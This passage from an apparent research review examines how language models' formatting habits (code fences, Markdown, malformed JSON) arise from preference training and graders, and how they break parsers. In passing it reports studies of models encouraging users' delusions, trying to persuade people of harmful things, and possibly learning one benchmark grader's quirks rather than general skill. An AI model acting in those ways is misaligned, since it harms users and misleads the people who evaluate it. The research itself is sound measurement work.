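GPT-4 gave far shorter replies in June to the mathematics questions and in the LangChain test, so the fences were not part of a general shift towards wordier answers. When Chen and colleagues sent it questions that it was supposed to decline, the average length of its replies fell from 652 characters to 141. These shorter replies count against the simple explanation that the model learned to please readers by saying more, but they don't rule out preference training, which doesn't have to make answers longer.

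GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also changed in the same direction on the programming test in the same release. This suggests a common cause, such as shared training data, but doesn't show which stage of training used that data.

### Later studies of changing models

Chen and colleagues compared two GPT-4 snapshots with different names, and a developer who had requested the March snapshot by name could have kept using it. The change was silent only for programs that requested plain "gpt-4". OpenAI announced that it would switch those to the June snapshot on June 27, 2023, so the new habit would have appeared in their output without anyone editing their code. People often overlook this distinction and cite the result as an example of a model changing silently under a fixed name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for instance, says that the drop happened "without any version change".

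Chishti and colleagues also ran a small check that is closer to the original programming test than most later work. They gave 25 prompts to seven versions of Claude, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, three to five times each. Some versions added explanations even though the prompt asked for code only. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next day.

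These results show that such faults still occurred in newer models, but the paper doesn't report how often. Chishti and colleagues collected the replies by hand from Claude's web interface, which doesn't reveal the exact version in use. With so few runs, the overnight failure could easily be due to chance.

Most of the other recent studies measure something other than format. For example, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) used the same test to compare how often three successive versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between March and June 2025, tried to persuade people of harmful things. In some of the most extreme categories, the last version tried about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones.

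Changes to a model that keeps the same name are harder to establish. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with GPT-5 from August and October 2025, held through the same programming interface. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging a user's delusions outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly the reverse. The comparison used only 14 prompts, and a different group ran the August test. However, the same two groups' results for the older GPT-4o barely changed between those dates, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

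*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a subtler shift between June and August 2026, in a model whose name carried no date. One of the biases it measured halved, while a closely related one did not change. The model also reasoned before answering more often, in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in the configuration the study later recovered. The paper describes this as a possible change of policy rather than capability, which is close to the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor drew three years earlier.

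Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews several of these studies and objects that none of them states how small a change it could have detected. Kaplan proposes starting with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how large a difference chance alone produces. By this standard, the original programming test could reliably detect only large changes. With 50 replies from each version and success rates near 50%, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. The 42-point fall was large enough to detect, but the test would have missed a regression that broke one reply in ten, which is enough to cause trouble in a working product.

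Other researchers have made detection far more sensitive by tracking token probabilities instead of any particular behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the first token of its reply and looked for lasting shifts. In trials on models they had altered themselves, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It found 37 likely changes across 29 of the live services.

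Of those 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host these models usually have no reason to retrain them, so many of the changes probably came from new software, different hardware or lower numerical precision. A change in output under the same model name therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model was retrained.

Many services don't reveal token probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change which is more likely. They tried this on 131 services and found suitable prompts for most. Either method could alert a developer to rerun their own format tests, but neither can distinguish a model that has started to fence its code from one that has moved to different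 graphics cards.

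## Training experiments: preference rewards and rewards checked by running the code

Researchers who train their own models can change one part of the training at a time, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-4. Their experiments show that a small bias in the ratings can become a strong formatting habit in the trained model, while its scores on programming tests barely change. Rewarding programs that run correctly doesn't necessarily undo the habit, because many graders extract the code from the reply before testing it. None of the experiments below measured how preference training alone affects the parse rate.

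### Pairs that differ only in format

Raters who tend to choose answers with bold text may be responding to quality, since better answers may contain more bold text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, separated the effect of format from that of quality by building matched pairs. They collected answers with a certain feature, such as bold text or a list, from seven open models and made a copy of each answer without it. They then gave 200 pairs per feature to GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an LLM judge, and to six open preference models. A judge that ignored format would choose each version half the time.

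GPT-4 Turbo chose bold text over the plain version 89.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Five of the six open models also chose bold text more often, with win rates from 77.5% to 99.25%, while the sixth chose the plain version more often.

The feature in the study most relevant to parsing is an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are five countries". GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answer with the opening in 78% of pairs and the answer without it in only 0.5%, and rated the rest as ties. Among the six open models, the opening's win rate was 85% for one, 59.5% for another, and below 50% for the other four, with a low of 21%. Training on these models' scores could therefore make a model chattier or terser, depending on which model is used. Zhang and colleagues did not test code fences.

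GPT-4 sometimes gave more weight to an answer's formatting than to its content. In one example, it compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and preferred the more rigorous one. When Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. They give two such examples but don't estimate how often this happens.

### From a few hundred pairs to a habit

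Next, Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models, and removed every answer that contained the features they were studying. A reward model trained on the remaining answers had a win rate of 51% for lists and 57.5% for bold text. With 200 test pairs, 57.5% is barely distinguishable from 50%.

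Adding pairs in which only the preferred answer had a given formatting feature, such as a list or bold text, raised that feature's win rate. About 100 such pairs (0.14% of the data) raised the win rate for lists to 71.5%. With about 500 pairs (0.7%), it reached 77.5% for lists and 88% for bold text.

A reward model can learn to favor formatted answers even when nobody tampers with the ratings. When Zhang and colleagues trained one without first removing the formatted answers, its win rates were 89% for bold text and 92.5% for lists, higher than in any of the runs with added pairs.

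A win rate measures how often the formatted answer scores higher, but not by how much, so it can't be used in the earlier odds formula to predict what a chat model will do. Zhang and colleagues measured a chat model's behavior directly. They had the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the researchers used those pairs for DPO training.

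They repeated this with four reward models, and bold text and lists became more common every time, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data, which had been almost neutral about lists. The matched pairs differ only in the list, but ordinary answers differ in other ways too. If answers with lists are also more thorough, a reward model that gives thorough answers higher scores will tend to score those answers higher, and DPO will make lists more common. Removing formatted answers from the ratings therefore does little to stop a model from learning to use more formatting.

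A second set of experiments began with a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning and almost never used bold text. Zhang and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, which repeats the DPO cycle in rounds, and PPO. In both methods, the model keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model keeps scoring them. All three runs used the reward model with added pairs for both bold text and lists. The last two rows of the table show models that other teams trained from the same starting point, with more preference data and no deliberately added bias.

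| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.37% | 27.0% | 63.4% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 64.0% |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| Another team's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 67.7% |

Iterative DPO raised the odds of bold text about a hundredfold, similar to the rise in the worked example about code fences. The match is partly luck, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model after each round, which lets the model drift further than the formula allows. The other team's iterative DPO produced even more bold text without any added pairs, while that team's PPO produced much less. The strength of the habit evidently depends heavily on the details of the training.

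A reward model can also learn to ignore format. Zhang and colleagues trained one to give two scores, one of them for quality, and penalised it when the quality score rose and fell with the number of bold words or list items. This lowered the win rate to 50.5% for answers with bold text and 53% for answers with lists, and the model remained about as accurate on a standard benchmark for reward models. Deleting the formatted answers instead removed 57% of the training pairs and made the reward model worse. The researchers used the corrected reward model to rank existing chat models, so the experiment doesn't show how a chat model trained with it would format its answers.

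### Whom the formatting pleases

A model, not people, rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so these training experiments show what happens when a model learns from another model's ratings, which may differ from the ratings people would give.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Affirmative openings appeared in 7.3% of the answers people chose and 6.5% of those they rejected. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of chosen answers and 15.8% of rejected ones. People also tended to choose longer answers. Overall, they found that people and GPT-4 both preferred length, bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. However, the Arena answers came from different models and also differed in quality, so the votes don't show that people chose answers for their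 formatting.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) directly compared people with LLM judges, using pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 pairs, picking the answer they would rather read and use. One chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of 57%. They made the same choice on only 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

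In 2025, five LLM judges compared the same 30 pairs. Soumik also measured the judges' preferences on ten coding questions, showing each pair in both orders. The last column is the share of Markdown choices minus the share of prose choices, in percentage points.

| Judge | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs | Net preference for Markdown, coding questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −15 |
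| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | +90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +85 |

Four of the five model judges, all but GPT-4o, chose Markdown more often than the two people did. The gap for Llama could be chance in a sample this small, but the gaps for Claude and both Gemini models are harder to explain by chance, so at least some of the preference for Markdown seems to come from the judges. A company that replaced its human raters with Gemini 2.5 Pro would train its model on a far stronger preference for Markdown than one that used GPT-4o.

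The human figure is too uncertain to show whether training on people's own ratings would make a model fence more of its replies. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 percentage points, so the true share could be from 44% to 70%, and two people may not be typical of raters. Suppose a model fences 10% of its replies before training and β is 0.1, as in the earlier example. If 44% of raters preferred fences, the model would fence 1% of its replies after training. If 57% did, it would fence 65%, and if 70% did, 99.8%.

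The comparison also calls for caution because the two people saw rendered Markdown, with real headings and bullet points. Soumik writes that this exactly matched what the judges saw, but the judges were language models, which receive the raw hash signs and asterisks. They therefore preferred the Markdown even in its raw form. They could in principle notice a code fence that would stop a parser, but they would need to know that a parser was going to process the answer, and in this study they were comparing answers for a human reader.

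The study also compared Markdown only with prose and did not test code fences separately. Readers who don't care about bullet points may still want code in a separate block.

### Programming skill and the alignment tax

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by this kind of training an alignment tax. This concern predates the one about code fences. Bai and colleagues mention that when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to keep benchmark scores from falling.

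Bai and colleagues found that their small models performed much worse after preference training. Their two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better on questions asked without examples and about the same when the prompt included examples. As mentioned earlier, small models also got worse on HumanEval, a programming test, while large ones improved.

Bai and colleagues found that preference training improved their largest model's results at every number of attempts they tested, up to 100 per problem. They checked this because preference training might make a model's answers less varied, which could help its first attempt but hurt its chances over many attempts. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings for the model with and without preference training, and kept the best result for each.

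The gain was modest, though, and the original model did slightly better than the preference-trained models when its prompt included a couple of code examples. The preference-trained models also had no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code. So the training probably made the models better at understanding prompts rather than at programming.

Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. After iterative DPO, the HumanEval score fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem out of 164, while the share of answers with bold text rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter. Math scores changed more. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the score rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and fell from 76.9% to 73.6% with PPO.

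A steady HumanEval score is weak evidence that a model's output is still usable, because the model only has to complete a function and the score doesn't distinguish a bad program from a good one with extra text around it. A change in formatting could therefore go unnoticed, or look like a loss of skill if the test doesn't allow extra text.

Bai and colleagues warn that preference training narrows the range of what a model writes, so the model may rarely produce any of the valid answers in a rigidly formatted test. They ran into this problem when testing which gendered word a model would use to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". The preference-trained models were less than a tenth as likely as the original ones to use any gendered word, so the researchers had to redesign the test. A program that expects a fixed format can't adapt in this way when a model stops giving answers in the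 expected form.

### When the grader runs the code

Training on checkable tasks replaces the rater with a program that runs the code. Such a program doesn't reward bold text, so this should favour usable code, but the effect depends on what the grader sends to the interpreter.

In *RLEF* (2024), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama models at Meta on competitive programming problems. The model gets up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it receives the error messages or wrong outputs and tries again. The final program earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests, including hidden ones, and −1 if it fails any. Any reply without valid code lowers the reward by another 0.2. Gehring and colleagues added this penalty because early models sometimes wrote invalid code in their intermediate attempts.

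Training with rewards from running the code raised the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate on new problems from 27.5% to 40.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 10.5% to 16.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on more than 300,000 successful conversations barely changed either model's success rate.

These rewards could hardly have taught the models to leave out code fences, because the prompt required them to put their code in triple backticks and to use the backticks for nothing else. In the sample conversations that Gehring and colleagues print, the replies contain a fenced program with no greeting or explanation. This format suits their grader, but a Python interpreter can't run it directly.

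The models were also tested on an extended version of HumanEval, where the larger one's score rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. In that test, each reply began with the function's opening lines, which were supplied to the model. This left no room for a greeting before the code, so the test couldn't have detected one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, write the extraction step into their training objective. Their reward for a reply a is

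    r( z, Ex(a) )

where z is a test and Ex is a function that extracts the code from the reply. The reward is 1 if the extracted code passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Two replies with the same code always earn the same reward, whether one of them has three paragraphs of explanation or none. This is the zero reward gap described earlier, which leaves an inherited habit as it was.

Liu and colleagues' method also shows that DPO doesn't require human preferences. A model writes several programs and several tests for each problem, and a computer runs every program against every test. DPO then trains on pairs in which the preferred program passed more tests. Both answers in a pair follow the same template, with a program, a fixed piece of connecting text and a test. The model therefore learns which program is better, but not whether to include the connecting text.

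Three kinds of grader would treat the same replies to the leap-year prompt very differently:

| Reply | Extracts fenced code, or uses the whole reply if there is no fence | Accepts only fenced code | Runs the whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function, nothing else | passes | fails | passes |
| Correct function in a fence | passes | passes | fails |
| Greeting, correct function in a fence, closing remark | passes | passes | fails |
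| Wrong function, nothing else | fails | fails | fails |

Extra text doesn't affect the first grader's score. The second grader teaches the model to use fences, but a greeting doesn't affect its score. Only the third rewards the model for leaving out everything except the code. Developers still have good reasons to extract the code. If the model fences nearly everything at the start of training, a grader that runs the whole reply will reject nearly all of its replies, leaving few successes to learn from. Extraction is also routine outside training. Soumik's judges had to return their verdicts as JSON, and for three of the five, the study's code had to find the JSON in free text.

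Even when the code is extracted from the reply, training can still discourage extra text if the penalty for drifting from the original model is summed over every token, because longer replies can then receive a larger penalty. Gehring and colleagues thought this bias towards short replies might be harmful, so they averaged the penalty over the tokens instead. This probably helped the models write longer programs, but it also removed one of the few things that discouraged closing remarks.

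### Partial credit for code that can be extracted

A more recent method gives the format a small reward of its own. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, wanted a model to write fast programs as well as correct ones, and scored each reply by how far it got:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The grader can't extract a program | −0.05 |
| The program doesn't compile | 0 |
| It compiles but doesn't run successfully | 0.05 |
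| It runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| It is correct | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on its speed |

The training method, GRPO, generates eight replies to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight programs fail in the same way, the model learns nothing. Giving partial credit to programs that get further lets the model learn from groups where no program is correct.

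Jing and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. On 306 new tasks, the share of programs that ran and gave correct results rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. Part of this rise may be a gain in usable output, but it's unclear how much. The original model mostly failed before the speed of its code could be measured, and the published results don't separate failures to extract the code from programs that crashed or gave wrong answers.

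The training also barely changed the number of correct programs on a second benchmark, which used different tasks and a different grader. If the model had become a much better programmer in general, its score there should have risen too. It may instead have learned what the first benchmark's grader required, such as the exact function signature, or how to handle that benchmark's kinds of problems. Either would help developers whose software closely resembles that grader, but would do little for others.

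The partial credit may not have been essential. Training with a simple reward for correct programs, with no partial credit, reached 50.0%. Removing partial credit from the full reward lowered the result to 39.5%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the simpler reward's result unless chance differences between training runs are large. Jing and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed and say that their comparisons can't establish whether any one component is necessary.

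The credit for format has a narrow effect because the lowest score applies only when the grader finds no program at all. A reply with a greeting, a code fence and a closing explanation can earn the full reward if its program is correct and fast. Some developers suspect that models trained with such lenient graders also learn to be careless about other formats, an idea discussed in the case reports below.

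### Rewarding the format itself

Developers can also make format the main goal of training. In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) asked models to reorganise documents into Markdown with a specified structure, such as nested lists or tables, without changing the content. They tested four versions of each of four small models from two families: the original, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with reinforcement learning, and one with both.

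The training stages barely changed the structure score. The original models scored between 0.954 and 0.971 out of 1, and no form of training changed any model's score by more than 0.007. Reinforcement learning alone changed the scores by less than 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning did bring the wording closer to the reference documents.

The structure score is a poor measure of format, so this result isn't good evidence that training has no effect on format. For this score, one language model summarises both the new document and the reference, and a second compares the summaries. A summary is unlikely to mention a missing backtick or a table row with one cell too few, so a document could score almost perfectly and still break a parser. The score was also part of the reward, so training did little to discourage such errors.

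Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may miss small errors that matter to particular parsers. They recommend automated checks, such as whether every code fence is closed and whether every table row has the same number of columns. They also point to ReFF, an earlier method that used format checkers as the reward and, by their account, improved compliance considerably without making the content worse. Making the reward depend on format errors would probably reduce them, although each checker covers only the rules written into it.

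### The missing measurement

None of these experiments isolates the effect of preference training on the parse rate. Zhang and colleagues changed the preferences, but the formatting they measured was bold text and lists in chat answers. Bai and colleagues measured programming but not format. Gehring and colleagues and Jing and colleagues started from models already trained for chat by their developers, so their results can't show what that training did. In *FMBench*, the reward was based on similarity to a reference document, not on preferences.

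Separate pieces of evidence show that LLM judges can prefer one format over another when the content is the same, that reward models learn such preferences from very little data, and that training then makes a model favor those formats consistently. It is still uncertain whether this formatting carries over from chat answers to prompts that ask for code only. A model could learn to use bold text in conversation and still return bare code on request, because the reward depends on the prompt.

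To test whether raters' taste in formatting makes output harder to parse, researchers could train two copies of one supervised fine-tuned model on the same prompts for the same number of steps. One copy would learn from ordinary ratings, and the other from ratings of paired answers with the same format, so that only content could affect the ratings. The researchers would then ask the starting model and both copies for code only or JSON only, and send the complete replies to a parser. A lower parse rate in the first copy than in the second would be the effect of the raters' taste in formatting, while a difference between the second copy and the starting model would be a side effect of further training. Running the same replies through an extractor would show whether the programs themselves had changed. Training each copy with several random seeds would guard against the chance variation that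 may have affected Jing and colleagues' results.

Zhang and colleagues already had most of what this requires, including the starting model, the biased reward models and the trained copies. They would only have needed to give those models some code-only prompts and run their replies unedited.

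## Compliance tests: correct answers that a parser rejects

In a compliance test, researchers ask a trained model to reply in a set format and pass the whole reply to a parser. Unlike the training experiments, these tests measure how often formatting makes the parser reject a correct answer. Galeone and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,319 school-level maths problems and asked for JSON. It solved 95.7% of them, but the parser rejected every reply because GPT-4o had put the JSON in a code fence.

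### One short prompt, four models

Galeone and colleagues also tested three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 9B from Google and Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba. All four models date from 2024. The problems came from GSM8K. A usable reply was a JSON object with the working in a "reasoning" field and the correct number in an "answer" field. When a reply didn't parse, a fallback program searched it for the answer so they could measure task accuracy separately.

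The main prompt was one a developer might write before seeing any of the model's output. It told the model to solve the problem step by step and then "respond with a JSON object" containing the two fields. The table shows the usable-output rate with this prompt and under three other conditions.

| Model | Short JSON prompt | Format enforced | Format enforced, with a maths prompt | Automatically rewritten prompt |
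|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | not tested | not tested | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

Gemma had the same fault as GPT-4o. With the short prompt, it solved 88.4% of the problems but fenced every reply. Llama and Qwen often returned JSON that the parser accepted, so fencing varies between models even with the same prompt. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) found similar variation in a smaller test on doctors' notes. A Mistral model returned bare JSON every time, DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added a fence, and some others added "helpful" text that made the JSON invalid.

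Galeone and colleagues also report that all four models had a usable-output rate of 0% when the prompt contained no format instructions. We can learn little about the models from this result, since the prompt didn't ask for JSON.

Even the short prompt allowed a code fence, because it specified a JSON object without ruling out anything around it. Many people would say that GPT-4o had followed the prompt.

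### Changing the prompt

The last column of the table comes from AloLab, a system that Galeone and colleagues built to rewrite prompts automatically. In each round, the target model answers 150 practice problems, and a program checks whether each reply parses and is correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the replies, lists the recurring faults and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version with the highest usable-output rate on 100 further problems. The researchers ran the whole process five times per model and averaged the results.

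The decisive change for Gemma was a ban on fences. The first rewritten prompt required a raw JSON object with "no markdown, no code blocks, no extra text" and included a second rule against wrapping the reply. It raised Gemma's usable-output rate from 0% to about 80% on the 100 further problems. GPT-4o also stopped using fences after AloLab added an explicit ban.

Galeone and colleagues argue, correctly, that nobody could have written the right prompt for Gemma without seeing its output, but reading a single reply would have been enough. AloLab needed thousands of calls to the target model and about 30 to Claude. It also depended on a capable rewriter. When Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, did the rewriting for Llama, the average fell from 84% to 61%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%.

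Automatic rewriting was more useful on MATH, a set of harder problems, because the fault was less obvious. The short prompt there suggested LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics in which commands begin with a backslash. A backslash inside a JSON string starts an escape sequence, and the `\s` in `\sqrt{5}` isn't a valid one, so the parser rejects the reply. AloLab added an instruction for Llama to write "sqrt(5)" instead. This rule and similar ones for fractions and other expressions raised the usable-output rate from 8.5% to 39.0% in one example.

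Galeone and colleagues give `\times` as an example of LaTeX that the parser rejects, but `\t` is a legal JSON escape for a tab. A standard parser would turn the multiplication sign into a tab followed by "imes" without reporting an error.

The two middle columns of the table show constrained decoding with a JSON grammar. Replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as with no system prompt, while AloLab's rewritten prompts left the speed roughly unchanged. Constrained decoding also produced less usable output than those prompts did. However, neither constrained condition included written format instructions, so the grammar forced the models into a format that they hadn't been told to use. More than half of Gemma's replies in the first condition were exact duplicates. These results are therefore weak evidence against combining constrained decoding with a good prompt.

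Other studies suggest that better prompt wording helps but often isn't enough. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a small model on the phone wrapped most of its early replies in code fences. After the developers added "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt, the model still fenced about 20% to 30% of its replies. Lee and Kang told nine models not to wrap a Markdown document in an outer fence, but the models did so in 19% of replies.

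For tool calls, a template can help more than a long explanation. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 300 function-calling requests. The model got 58.0% right with no extra guidance, 69.3% with a page of instructions covering both procedure and format, and 79.3% with only the output template from those instructions. On one question about compound interest, the model supplied all the right values but left out the function's name, and the template corrected this.

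### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* tested nine models in August 2026 and provides the newest detailed results. Each model answered questions in three steps and had to return JSON matching a different schema at each step. The prompt included the schema and asked for JSON only. A program passed every reply, including retries, to a strict validator without removing anything.

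| Model | Attempts, including retries | Rejected | Rejected because of a fence | Would still fail without the fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | 0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | 0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% |
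| GPT-5.6, three versions | 787 | 4.3% | 0% | 4.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 put code fences around its output in all 475 first attempts, despite the instruction to return only JSON. After it received the parser's error message, 165 of the second attempts still had a fence, and none of the later ones did. A more forceful prompt and a prompt with examples were both associated with lower rates of fencing, but the study tested them on small, unmatched samples.

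Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used a fence, even in a further 324 attempts with a looser schema, but the later Sonnet 5 used a fence in about one attempt in eight. A developer who switched to the newer model and kept the same prompt and parser could have seen a format regression. Sonnet 5 doesn't let developers change the temperature, so the two models ran at different temperatures, which may explain some of the difference.

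GPT-4o fenced none of its 250 replies in this study, although it had fenced every reply to the short prompt in Galeone and colleagues' test. The two studies used different tasks and may have used different snapshots of the model, but the instruction to return only JSON probably explains much of the change. In 29 of its 40 rejected replies, GPT-4o returned a copy of the schema instead of the data.

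Many of the other rejections were for small schema violations that a person would hardly notice. Sonnet 4.6 often exceeded a length limit, for example by writing 417 characters where the schema allowed 400. With looser limits, the share of the same replies that were rejected fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. GPT-5.6 gave a building at 888 7th Avenue the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which broke a rule that identifiers must start with a letter.

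In larger tests, most of the recent models score highly for valid JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 19 of the models produced invalid JSON less than 2% of the time. The worst, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, did so 13.2% of the time. GPT-5.4's JSON matched the schema in 99.97% of cases, but only 48.6% of its replies matched the reference answer in every field. That 48.6% is a harsh measure of usable output because the test requires exact matches, so "United States" is wrong if the reference says "American".

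Longer and messier inputs lowered the scores. GPT-5.4's share of valid replies fell to 92.0% on text converted from scanned documents and to 86.9% on meeting transcripts. The test limited replies to 2,048 tokens, so some failures may have been objects cut off before the closing bracket.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra et al., 2026) tested models on schemas that developers had written to collect data from web pages. GPT-5.6 matched the schema in 98.8% of 2,761 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.3%. On the 32 most complex schemas, GPT-5.6's rate fell to 84.4%. Both models ran in a JSON mode, a setting that asks the company's service to return JSON, so these figures don't show how often the models would match the schema with a prompt alone.

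### What counts as a failure

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because a reply that fails one test can pass another. The 2023 benchmark IFEval gives models instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Its instruction to reply in JSON allows a code fence, and its checker removes the fence before parsing, so GPT-4o's fenced maths answers would have passed that check. Singh and colleagues cite later research which found that models had overfitted to existing tests of this kind, so high scores may not carry over to new instructions.

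JSONSchemaBench mainly tests tools for constrained decoding rather than models. It runs about 10,000 real schemas through six of these tools and measures how many schemas each one supports and how fast it runs. A low score can mean that the tool doesn't support part of the schema language, regardless of what the model would have written on its own.

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 formats, including CSV tables, web pages and vector drawings. In some tasks the model produces new output, and in others it converts one format into another. The scores measure whether the output follows the format and has the right structure, so a valid file with a missing part can lose marks. Singh and colleagues report that o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 75.58 on this test.

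The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls the right function with the right values. For many tasks, it parses the call and compares its structure with a reference, so differences in spacing don't matter. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two ways a model can take the test. In prompt mode, the test puts descriptions of the functions in the prompt and looks for a call in the raw text of the reply. In native mode, the service returns the call in a separate field, so extra text is mainly a risk in prompt mode.

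EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for a testing library, lists format sensitivity among the abilities that the current version of the benchmark covers. But format sensitivity doesn't count towards the overall score, so a developer can't tell from that score whether a model will keep to a format. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the results, tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the score and conversations with several turns another 30%. The remaining 30% covers simpler calls and requests for which the model should not call a function. In October 2026, the page listed 56 model variants with scores from 7.2 to 77.5.

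A small detail of the scorer can greatly change the results. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, one set of instructions led a model to label the function "function_name" instead of "name", and the standard scorer rejected these calls. Of the 48 answers that appeared to get worse, 35 were correct once the study treated the two labels as equivalent.

Some researchers avoid this by making the scorer lenient. The scorer in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) accepts Python-style calls, JSON and answers inside special tags, then requires the function and its values to match exactly. This is a sensible way to measure reasoning, but the study also used it as a training reward, which gave the model no incentive to settle on any one of those formats.

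*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on the same tasks with five kinds of format instruction. Across 140,000 replies, differences in parse rate accounted for much of the difference in measured accuracy. Some differences in benchmark scores may therefore reflect formatting rather than ability.

### Why these tests can't identify the cause

All four models that Galeone and colleagues tested had some form of preference training, yet with the same prompt their usable-output rates ranged from 0% to 74%. Preference training therefore doesn't always lead a model to put its JSON in code fences. It may still have led GPT-4o and Gemma to do so, if their raters or reward models favoured fences and the others' didn't. Differences in the models' supervised training examples could also produce this pattern.

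*Less Is More* attributes the fences to the large amount of Markdown in training data. That explanation is plausible, but the developers didn't test it. All the compliance tests described here used finished models, not versions saved before and after each stage of training.

The change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 is no easier to trace to a cause than the one in GPT-4, because Anthropic could have changed any stage of training.

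### Is a strict parser a fair test?

GPT-4o scored 0%, but a developer can remove the fences with one line of code. Doing so would probably have raised the score to nearly 95.7%, slightly more than the 95.2% that AloLab achieved by rewriting the prompt. The corresponding figures for Gemma are 88.4% and 87.4%. On GSM8K, AloLab's elaborate process therefore gave these two models little benefit over a simple extractor.

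Many developers clean up replies before parsing them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for JSON in free text and repaired the replies afterwards, because not every service they used could enforce the format. A strict parser would have rejected some replies that they could use.

The strict test is still right for a program that has no extractor, such as the Redis memory server that stored memories without topics. A lenient test could give Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 similar scores, and a developer with a strict parser would discover the code fences only after switching models.

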